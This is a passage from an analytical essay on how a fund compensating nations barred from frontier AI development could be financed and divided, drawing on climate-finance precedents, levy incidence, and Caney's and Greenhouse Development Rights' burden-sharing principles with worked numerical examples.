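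Climate campaigners have long wanted a short list of that kind. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede traced greenhouse gases to the companies and state industries that had produced the fuel and cement. He collected production records going back to 1854, subtracted the oil and gas used in products like plastics and asphalt, and calculated how much carbon dioxide the rest would release when burned. He then added the companies' own emissions, such as gas they vented or flared. He attributed 63 per cent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers. Fifty were investor-owned companies such as Chevron and ExxonMobil, 31 were state-owned companies and nine were industries run directly by governments.

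Heede's list has had practical effects. In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws to charge large fossil fuel producers for the cost of adapting to climate change. New York sought 75 billion dollars over 25 years. The federal government sued both states to block the laws. Critics of such laws usually object that drivers and power stations burned most of the fuel, not the companies that sold it.

That complaint has less force against charging frontier firms. A customer who asks a model to summarise a contract does not add to the danger the way a driver adds to carbon dioxide emissions. Perhaps a dozen companies make the decisions that create most of the danger, such as how large a system to train and how carefully to test it. Heede, though, could compare producers by the carbon their products release. A tonne of coal gives off about the same amount whoever mines it, whereas two training runs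 of the same size can differ greatly in danger. His figures also show that charging producers can mean charging governments, because 40 of the 90 producers he studied were state-owned or state-run.

### Promises to share a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, a binding contract in which an AI firm promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a size that no company has come near. Signing would cost the firm little, because it would probably never have to pay, and would earn it some goodwill.

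O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the idea with bands like those of an income tax, based on the firm's profit as a share of world output. The last column assumes that world output is 100 trillion dollars a year, slightly less than it is now.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band to give away | Band in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing | up to 100 billion |
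| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 100 billion to 1 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1 trillion to 10 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | above 10 trillion |

Saudi Aramco made a profit of about 161 billion dollars in 2022, one of the largest annual profits any company has ever made. Under these bands it would have given away roughly 600 million. A single firm would have to make slightly more than a trillion dollars in profit to owe 10 billion. The clause was designed for a world in which AI has made one or two companies extraordinarily rich, but restricted nations would begin losing money much earlier.

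OpenAI tried something similar. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it limited investors' returns, with those in the first round able to receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Dennis and colleagues reported that at the start of 2025 OpenAI was planning to drop the limit to attract investors. It did so that October, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and investors got ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more if its value rises enough.

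The foundation may well end up richer than it would have under the cap. But the cap lasted only until it got in the way of raising money, and outsiders who hoped to benefit had no power to keep it. A restricted nation would need to be able to enforce such a promise itself.

Anthropic appears to have made a more immediate commitment. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), 5 per cent of the company's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". If the company were worth two trillion dollars, as some press reports expected before it listed, the fund would hold 100 billion, enough to cover a bill of 10 billion dollars a year for ten years. Restricted nations would still depend on whoever ran the fund to pay them.

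### How the oil industry pays for spills

Oil companies have paid a compulsory international levy for decades. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, governments agreed on a two-layer system of compensation for spills. The ship's owner pays first, whether or not anyone was careless, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. If that is not enough, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which the levy finances, pay more, up to a higher limit.

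To finance these funds, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year in a member country pays a charge on each tonne. Governments report how much each company received, and the companies pay the funds directly. The charge varies each year with the claims the funds expect. A refinery in Japan may therefore help pay for a spill off Spain that it had nothing to do with, on the reasoning that the whole trade creates the risk.

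An AI fund could copy much of this. Chips are physical goods, and American rules already require suppliers to measure the processing performance they deliver to certain customers. A fund could charge every company that receives more than a set amount of computing capacity a year, regardless of its earnings or how dangerous its models are. More than 120 countries belong to the main oil fund, so administering such a fund is evidently manageable.

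The international oil spill funds compensate people for damage, including fishermen and hotel owners who lose income after a spill. They don't pay anyone for agreeing not to ship oil. The United States stayed out of them and set up its own fund, financed by a tax on each barrel. The international funds can work without the United States, but an AI fund that didn't include it would lose most of the firms it was meant to charge.

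### Ten billion dollars from two firms

A levy on revenue is the easiest to calculate. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached 81 billion dollars by the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's was 50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Together that makes 131 billion, so the levy would be

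10 ÷ 131 = about 7.6 per cent.

Anthropic would pay about 6.2 billion and OpenAI about 3.8 billion.

These annualised revenue figures, or run rates, are rough and unaudited. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) says companies often calculate a run rate by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Anthropic's figure comes from its listing documents, but OpenAI's comes from people the Journal didn't name. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify OpenAI's figure.

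The two companies also count revenue differently, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon and OpenAI doesn't. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had earlier given investors a September figure approaching 70 billion, mainly because it was trying to match Anthropic's method. With 70 billion for OpenAI, the levy falls to 6.6 per cent, but OpenAI's part of the bill rises from 3.8 to 4.6 billion. If the levy used what the two firms took in between July and September, about 27 billion, and assumed the same for every other quarter, the rate would be 9.3 per cent. Any treaty would need its own definition of revenue, and the firms would fight over it.

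### Why a levy on revenue is hard on a firm that loses money

Revenue is what a company takes in before paying its costs. A levy of 7.6 per cent on revenue takes about a quarter of the profit of a company that keeps 30 cents of every dollar, and nearly all the profit of one that keeps 8 cents.

Anthropic is close to the second case. Between April and June it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, its first operating profit in the six quarters that its listing documents cover. The levy would have taken about $880 million, nine tenths of that profit. In the next quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which the levy would have more than tripled.

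OpenAI's position is much worse. Its third-quarter revenue was about 10 billion dollars, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of 10.9 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of 13.5 billion for the loss. On either figure, OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, so the levy would come out of investors' money.

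OpenAI could still pay a levy of 3.8 billion dollars a year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company is on course to use up 45 billion dollars in 2026 and 40 billion in 2027, and OpenAI says it had more than 130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. At the 2027 rate, that money would last a little over three years, and the levy would shorten that by about three months. The levy rate would also fall if the firms grew. OpenAI expects revenue of 105 billion in 2027, although it has been missing its targets lately.

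A tax on profit would be gentler, but at present it would raise almost nothing. Anthropic reported a net loss of about 104 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) explains that about 94 billion of this came from non-cash changes in the value of instruments such as convertible notes. The operating loss was only about 1.3 billion. Tax law may not treat those changes as losses, but the gap shows how far a company's reported profit can be from what it could afford to pay.

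A company like Google, which can pay for its AI from advertising, could also afford the levy more easily than a start-up could. If the levy covered every developer, it might strengthen firms that are already ahead, so a treaty would probably need to exempt small ones. People who think frontier firms are moving too fast may not mind that the levy slows them down.

### Billing the people who use it

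Users gain from frontier AI more widely than anyone else. Companies earn only what users pay, and most users pay nothing. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users. Charging each of them 8.50 dollars a year, which seems modest for something so useful, would raise about 10 billion dollars.

OpenAI has no way to collect a charge from users who don't subscribe. If only subscribers paid, the charge would be 100 dollars each, and many would cancel. Many of the biggest customers are businesses, which would add the charge to their prices. Governments could instead use an ordinary sales tax, but then people who never use AI would also pay.

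A charge on users works better when every user already buys a ticket. In 2006 France began adding a levy to the price of flights leaving the country, from one euro for a short economy flight to 40 euros for a long one in business class. The levy was simple to collect because airlines already took payment from every passenger. Most of the money went to Unitaid, an international agency that helps poor countries get treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Because the levy applied to departures from France, relatively few people in the countries it was meant to help had to pay it.

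### Who ends up paying a levy on firms

If OpenAI has to pay, the cost may fall on its customers, its workers or its shareholders. OpenAI can raise its prices, hire fewer people or pay them less. Any cost it doesn't pass on in these ways reduces the value of its shareholders' stake.

The split depends largely on who can most easily go elsewhere. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage by which buyers or sellers change how much they trade when the price changes by 1 per cent. In a competitive market, customers bear roughly

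supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If a 1 per cent change in price moves supply by 3 per cent and demand by 1 per cent, customers bear three quarters of the levy. If it moves supply by 1 per cent and demand by 3 per cent, they bear a quarter. The formula is less reliable for an industry with only a few large sellers, but a programmer who can switch to a free Chinese model will still bear less than a bank that has built its systems around Claude.

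Technology companies have passed similar charges on to their customers before. When France put a 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3 per cent. Google later added 2 per cent to the price of advertisements shown in Britain and 5 per cent in Austria, matching the taxes there. Workers may pay too. In a 2018 study of German towns, Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch found that workers bore about half of a local tax on company profits through lower wages. Leading AI engineers are probably better protected, because so many companies want them.

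A firm would keep only 92.4 cents of each dollar after the levy, so it would have to raise its prices by 8.3 per cent to pass on the whole amount. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of one of Anthropic's models cost about 18 dollars a month in early 2025. That was trivial for most Americans, but it was about 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Passing on the whole levy would have added a dollar and a half a month.

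Restricted nations would therefore pay part of their own compensation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that customers bear 60 per cent of the 10 billion dollars and that 15 per cent of sales are in restricted nations. Users there would pay 900 million dollars in higher prices, so their countries would receive 10 billion but gain only 9.1 billion. The fund would have to raise about 11 billion to make up the full loss. Money would also move within each country, since a small software company in São Paulo would pay more for its tools while the Brazilian treasury received the compensation.

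People in poor, unrestricted countries would do worse. A Kenyan clinic would pay higher prices and Kenya would receive nothing, so some of the money would go from Kenya to Singapore.

### Keeping poorer users out of the bill

The simplest remedy is to charge the levy only on sales in rich countries, as France charged only flights from France. The digital taxes suggest that companies would then raise prices mainly where they were taxed. If 30 per cent of the two firms' sales were in restricted or poor countries, exempting those sales would mean raising the levy on the rest from 7.6 to 10.9 per cent to collect the same amount. Customers could avoid some of it by buying through a subsidiary in an exempt country.

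A treaty could also require lower prices in certain countries. Dennis and colleagues point out that Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already choose to charge different prices in different countries. They doubt that AI companies can cut prices much further while losing money, and people in rich countries could get the cheaper rate by using software that hides their location. Still, in August 2025 OpenAI introduced a subscription in India that cost less than a quarter of its standard plan. Restricted nations might prefer part of their compensation as a rebate for their users, which would reach the São Paulo software company more directly than a payment to the treasury.

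Taking shares instead of cash avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's 3.8 billion dollars is about 0.3 per cent of the 1.25 trillion at which investors recently valued the company. If OpenAI issued new shares of that value to the fund each year, its existing shareholders would own slightly less of the company. The cost would not rise with each sale, so OpenAI would have no particular reason to raise prices, and it could pay even while losing money. Dennis and colleagues describe a related proposal in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally.

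The fund would have to sell the shares to get cash, since Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future". The shares might also collapse. And a restricted nation that owned part of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI stayed ahead, even though it objects to being kept behind.

### Letting governments off

If firms pay for everything, governments can restrict whomever they like at no cost to themselves. The US government wrote the chip controls, and some of the companies that would get the bill have lost money because of them. Nvidia wrote off 4.5 billion dollars in 2025 after the government abruptly required a licence for a chip the company had designed for China. The government has also tried to profit from the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of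 the proceeds. A restricted nation could fairly argue that any such money belongs in a compensation fund, though there will be little of it while Nvidia isn't shipping the chip.

It would be better to make governments pay first and let them recover the money from their firms. The treaty would fix what each leading state owes every year, and each state would decide whether to use a levy, a tax on profits or shares. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the United States would still owe the same amount. American taxpayers would cover any shortfall from a badly designed levy. Malaysia would not have to argue about how OpenAI counts its sales. The treaty behind the main oil fund already allows something similar by letting a government take over its companies' contributions.

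Governments that compensate restricted nations may never recover the money from AI firms. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the government cleans up toxic sites and pursues the companies responsible. Taxes on oil and chemical companies covered sites where the government could find no one to pay. Congress let the taxes expire in 1995, and within a decade ordinary taxpayers were paying most of the cost of those sites. Congress did not restore the taxes until 2021 and 2022. Had an AI compensation scheme followed the same course, restricted nations would still have received their money, but AI firms would have escaped the taxes for a quarter of a century.

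That arrangement would also suit China better than a levy on firms. The leading Chinese companies have only about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a 7.6 per cent levy on it would raise about a billion dollars. If China's share of the bill exceeded that, Beijing would have to pay the rest from its general budget.

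## Combining the principles to divide a fund

If governments pay restricted nations and then recover the money from their firms, a treaty needs a rule for what each government owes. Any of the three principles could supply one, but each has gaps, and many climate ethicists prefer to combine the principles rather than rely on one alone.

### Why one principle is not enough

Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, tests the principles with imaginary cases. If global warming turned out to be entirely natural, then under polluter pays nobody would owe anything to the people losing their homes, even if rich countries could easily help them. In an example Page takes from Caney, a country that was still poor but had emitted as much as Britain over the years would owe as much as Britain under the same principle.

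Ability to pay has the opposite fault, because it ignores how countries became rich. Page suspects that the principle appeals to people partly because they assume the rich countries also caused the problem. He concludes that a satisfactory answer has to reconcile at least contribution, benefit and ability.

The principles can be combined loosely, so that a country that owes nothing under one may still owe something under another, or strictly, so that a country pays only if it meets more than one test, such as being both a polluter and rich. The choice matters more for AI than for climate change, because many rich countries, such as Norway, did little to create the danger from AI. Mintz-Woo notes that strict combinations may answer some of the objections to the separate principles, but may also leave too few payers to cover the bill. A rule that charged only rich contributors to the danger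 from AI might apply to the United States and, depending on the wealth threshold, China. If either refused to pay, nobody else would owe the shortfall.

### Contributors first, then the rich

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, defends a loose combination of the principles, applied in order. People should first bear the cost of the climate change they have caused, unless that would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy should then cover the Remainder, which is the harm from natural warming, the emissions of people now dead and the unavoidable emissions of the poor.

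Caney would ask less of someone whose fortune didn't come from excessive emissions than of an equally rich person whose fortune did. Both can object that a tax discourages people from creating wealth and restricts their freedom, but only the first can add that she is entitled to her money because it came about justly, so she has more reason to complain.

He then questions why only climate injustice should count. Someone whose family grew rich from the slave trade can't claim to be entitled to the money either, even if the trade produced hardly any carbon dioxide. So Caney would ask more of anyone whose wealth came from injustice of any kind, though he acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how much more.

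Caney sets the beneficiary-pays principle aside, having criticised it elsewhere, but gains still matter in his theory. He asks more of people with unjust wealth, and he thinks that people who couldn't have known they were doing harm should pay only as much as they gained from it.

For AI, the contributors' share would be the losses that the leaders made necessary by racing or crowding the field. The Remainder would be the losses of nations whose projects would have been too dangerous even if nobody had gone before them. Nobody in particular caused that danger, just as nobody causes natural warming. The other two parts of Caney's Remainder hardly apply, because most of the people who built frontier AI are alive and nobody needs to train a frontier model to meet their basic needs.

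Under Caney's rule about unjust wealth, American companies' gains from the chip controls would count as unjust if the controls were really protectionism, which seems reasonable. But the rule would also have an odd effect: a country that grew rich from its colonies would pay more into an AI fund than one that grew rich from fishing, though neither source of wealth had anything to do with AI. That follows from Caney's argument, but few governments would sign an AI treaty that began by judging their colonial past.

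Caney also argues against leaving the cost of climate change to future people, even though they will probably be richer than we are and so might seem to be the ones who should pay under the ability-to-pay principle. He replies that preventing climate change now costs less than coping with it later, and that it is wrong to injure people knowingly and plan to compensate them afterwards. Leading states that expect AI to make them much richer might be tempted to make restricted nations wait for payment. But they could borrow against that expected wealth and pay now, so that their future taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

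### Scoring responsibility and capacity

Negotiators can use Caney's theory to decide whom to ask for money, but not how much to ask for. In *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (2007), Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha proposed a way to calculate each country's share, called the Greenhouse Development Rights framework. Under this framework, people on low incomes owe nothing towards the cost of dealing with climate change, because they have more urgent things to spend their money on. Everyone else owes something, wherever they live, and a country's bill is the total for its people.

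Baer and colleagues put the global poverty line at about 16 dollars a day, or 6,000 dollars a year, adjusted for local prices. Above that line, problems such as malnutrition and high infant mortality start to become rare. They set a "development threshold" somewhat higher, at 9,000 dollars a year in the first edition and 7,500 in the second, to leave people a little more than the bare necessities.

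A country's capacity is the sum of each person's income above the threshold. Baer and colleagues illustrate this with two invented countries, Fairland and Unfairland, each with a million people and an average income of 5,000 dollars. Everyone in Fairland earns 5,000. In Unfairland, 98 per cent earn 3,000 and the other 2 per cent earn 103,000. With the threshold at 7,500, Fairland has no capacity, while Unfairland has 1.91 billion dollars, all from its 20,000 rich people. The UN scale of assessments would treat the two countries alike because it uses national averages. That is a drawback for an AI fund, because AI has made a small number of people very rich, some of them in countries where most people are not.

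A country's responsibility is its carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, leaving out those that come from spending below the threshold. A family's cooking fuel doesn't count, but a businessman's flights do. The framework then combines the two measures in a Responsibility and Capacity Indicator (RCI):

RCI = aC + bR

C is the country's share of the world's capacity, R is its share of the world's responsibility, and a and b are weights that add up to 1. The standard version sets both at 0.5. According to the 2007 estimates, the United States had 31.8 per cent of the world's capacity and 37.0 per cent of its responsibility. Its share of the bill would therefore be

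(0.5 × 31.8) + (0.5 × 37.0) = 34.4 per cent.

India had 17 per cent of the world's people but would owe less than half of one per cent of the bill. Baer and colleagues estimated that if the bill came to 1 per cent of world output, people above the threshold would pay an average of 780 dollars a year in the United States, 142 in China and 51 in India.

The Climate Equity Reference Project, which continues this work, suggests using the index to divide the cost of any global effort on climate change. The capacity half would also work for an AI fund, because it measures only income. The responsibility half would need a substitute for tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody has agreed on one. Friedman's formula for the riskiness of a frontier firm might be a starting point.

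### Ten billion dollars from four states

Suppose that four states have to raise 10 billion dollars a year for restricted nations. A hosts most of the frontier firms, and B, which is poorer, hosts the rest. C is rich and D is middle-income, and neither hosts any. The figures are invented. A accounts for 70 per cent of the contribution to the danger and B for the other 30. A receives 55 per cent of the benefit, B 15, C 25 and D 5. A has 45 per cent of the ability to pay, B 15, C 35 and D 5.

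The table shows each state's bill in billions of dollars. Equal weighting averages a state's bills under the three principles, so A pays (7.0 + 5.5 + 4.5) ÷ 3 = 5.67 billion. The last row follows Caney's order. Contributors pay the first 6 billion in proportion to their contribution, and all four states divide the other 4 billion by ability to pay. A therefore pays 4.2 billion as a contributor and 1.8 billion as a rich country.

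| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 7.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Beneficiary pays | 5.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Ability to pay | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 5.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Contributors first, then ability | 6.00 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

A pays the most under every rule, and because it pays the most under each principle separately, it would also pay the most under any weighted average of them. A's negotiators could still argue about whether it should pay 4.5 billion or 7 billion. D never pays more than half a billion.

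C pays nothing if contribution is the only test and 3.5 billion if ability is. If negotiators take a weighted average of contribution and ability and ignore benefit, B pays more than C only when contribution has more than 40 per cent of the weight.

The formula for combining the scores can matter as much as the weights. The current version of Greenhouse Development Rights adds the capacity and responsibility scores, and with equal weights it would charge C 1.75 billion. The 2007 version raised responsibility to the power of 0.4 and capacity to the power of 0.6, then multiplied the results. C's responsibility is zero, so it would have paid nothing however rich it was. A would have paid about 7.3 billion and B about 2.7 billion.

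Greenhouse Development Rights (2009), a post on the project's website, says that the switch to adding made the results more reasonable for unusual countries and changed little for most. The choice matters little for climate change because every rich country has emitted a good deal of carbon dioxide, but for AI it determines whether countries like Norway pay at all.

In Caney's version, the 6 billion is meant to be a factual estimate of how much of the restricted nations' loss the leaders made necessary. If negotiators raised the estimate by a billion, A would pay 250 million more and B 150 million more, while C would pay 350 million less and D 50 million less. So C has a strong interest in showing that the danger comes from racing, while A would do better to argue that any new project is dangerous in itself.

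B might ask for relief because it is poorer. Under Caney's rule, it would qualify if paying its full 1.8 billion as a contributor pushed people below a decent standard of living. Suppose the others excused it from 1 billion of that. The billion would join the Remainder, and B would still pay 15 per cent of it, so B's total bill would fall by 850 million to 1.55 billion. C's would rise by 350 million. But B's government could probably raise the full amount from its frontier firms and their investors without taking anything from its farmers, in which case it wouldn't qualify.

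C also has a better objection if A imposed the restriction alone, because a rich bystander shouldn't have to pay for a policy in which it had no say. The same goes for D. If C and D both dropped out, A and B would divide the Remainder in proportion to their ability to pay, so A would pay 7.2 billion in total and B 2.8 billion. Caney's order therefore suits a treaty that all four states have signed better than it suits American chip controls.

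### China on both sides

China most resembles State B, except that it is also subject to the chip controls, so it has a claim on the fund as well as an obligation to pay into it.

In the climate debate, Caney argued against applying polluter pays strictly to China. China's carbon dioxide emissions had overtaken America's in 2006, but they came to 4.7 tonnes per person, against 19.3 in the United States. People in China were also much poorer, and Caney thinks it wrong to make people cut their emissions if that keeps them from reaching a decent standard of living.

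Comparing countries per person doesn't carry over well to AI. It makes sense for the atmosphere if everyone has a right to an equal share. An equal right to frontier AI projects would let China have about four times as many as the United States, but a large population doesn't make a careless laboratory any safer. Poverty is a better reason for charging China less. A threshold like the one in Greenhouse Development Rights already allows for it by ignoring the incomes of poor Chinese people, but would not exempt the shareholders of China's AI companies.

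A formula would also keep up with China's growth better than a fixed list. The 1992 climate convention lists the countries that must provide money, and China still isn't one of them. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, which uses a formula instead, China's projected share of the climate bill rose from 5.5 per cent in 2010 to 10.4 per cent in 2020 and 15.3 per cent in 2030.

So China should pay something towards the losses of countries like Malaysia and Brazil if its companies' racing has helped make those countries' restraint necessary. Whether China should also receive money depends mainly on whether the American controls guard against its plans for frontier AI or merely shield American companies from competition, because the United States has wronged China only in the second case.

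China's debt and its claim involve different countries, so China couldn't refuse to compensate Malaysia on the grounds that the United States hadn't compensated China. In a common fund, however, what China owes could be offset against what it is owed, and the result depends on who pays for China's loss.

Suppose 2 billion of the 10 billion is for B's loss under A's controls and the other 8 billion is for everyone else's losses. The states use the contributors-first rule, with contributors paying 60 per cent of the cost.

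| Treatment of B's claim | B pays | B receives | B's net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has no claim, so the fund needs only 8 billion | 1.92 | 0 | pays 1.92 |
| All four states share the cost of B's loss | 2.40 | 2.00 | pays 0.40 |
| A alone pays for B's loss | 1.92 | 2.00 | receives 0.08 |

The middle row is right for a loss that B accepts as part of a common effort, because B should then bear some of the cost. The last row is right if A has wronged B, because it would be odd to make B pay 480 million dollars towards its own compensation.

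Neither government is likely to accept the reasoning behind its row. The Americans would have to admit that the controls were unjust, or the Chinese would have to admit that they deserved them. The two could agree on amounts without agreeing on reasons, as governments did with the ozone fund, perhaps by setting China's contribution a little lower than the formula implies. The United States could also offer to lift the controls on China if both joined a treaty limiting frontier AI. That would stop China's loss from growing, and Beijing might value it more than the 2 billion.

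### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Someone has to choose the weights, and no philosopher has shown that contribution should count for 50 per cent rather than 40. Baer and colleagues concede that their numbers have "elements of arbitrariness". Between the two editions, they changed the threshold, the weights and the formula.

Equal weights aren't neutral. Rich countries tend to have a large share of both the benefit and the ability to pay, so averaging all three principles counts something close to wealth twice and contribution once. The result also depends on how many principles are included. Suppose A alone had imposed the restriction, and negotiators added the restrictor-pays argument. With the four principles weighted equally, A's bill would rise from 5.67 to 6.75 billion and C's would fall from 2 to 1.5 billion, without any change in a country's wealth or conduct.

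Governments will also work out what each set of weights would cost them before deciding which is fairest, so C will argue for more weight on contribution and A for more weight on wealth.

The Greenhouse Development Rights project responded to this problem by letting users of the Stockholm Environment Institute's online *Climate Equity Reference Calculator* change the weights, the date from which emissions count and how steeply the charge rises with income. The institute says the tools don't produce a single "correct" result. The project has also published an "equity band", a range between low and high sets of assumptions about fairness. Greenhouse Development Rights says it is easier to argue that the low end is too low than that the high end is too high.

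Agreeing on a range may be enough to get a fund started. Under every rule in the first table, A pays at least 4.5 billion and B at least 1.5 billion, while C and D each pay nothing under at least one rule. So if the four states agree that the right answer lies somewhere in the table, they have agreed on who will pay 6 billion of the 10. If they also agree that contribution can't be the only test, C has to pay at least 1.4 billion and D at least 0.2 billion, which leaves 2.4 billion in dispute.

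Choosing a point within the range by compromise is no worse than what governments do in other areas. The UN gives poor countries a discount of up to 80 per cent on their contributions, and nobody derived that number from a theory of justice. Setting a speed limit at 70 miles an hour rather than 68 is arbitrary, though setting it at 70 rather than 150 is not. If each of the four states paid the midpoint between its lowest and highest bills in the first table, they would pay 5.75, 2.25, 1.75 and 0.25 billion. These amounts add up to exactly 10 billion and match the bills under the current Greenhouse Development Rights formula, because in this example the lowest and highest bills come from polluter pays and ability to pay.

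However, the range depends on which rules are included. A state could widen it by proposing a rule that nobody else took seriously, such as an equal charge for every person in the world. C would fight to keep polluter pays as a separate rule, since it is the only one under which C owes nothing. The range also leaves C and D less certain than A and B of what they will owe. A's highest bill in the table is about one and a half times its lowest and B's is twice its lowest, while C's runs from nothing to 3.5 billion and D's from nothing to half a billion.

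Every state should pay the midpoint of its range from the start, then get a refund or a further bill once the states agree on a rule. If the fund instead began by collecting only the 6 billion that nobody disputes, C would pay nothing until there was an agreement and would have no reason to reach one.
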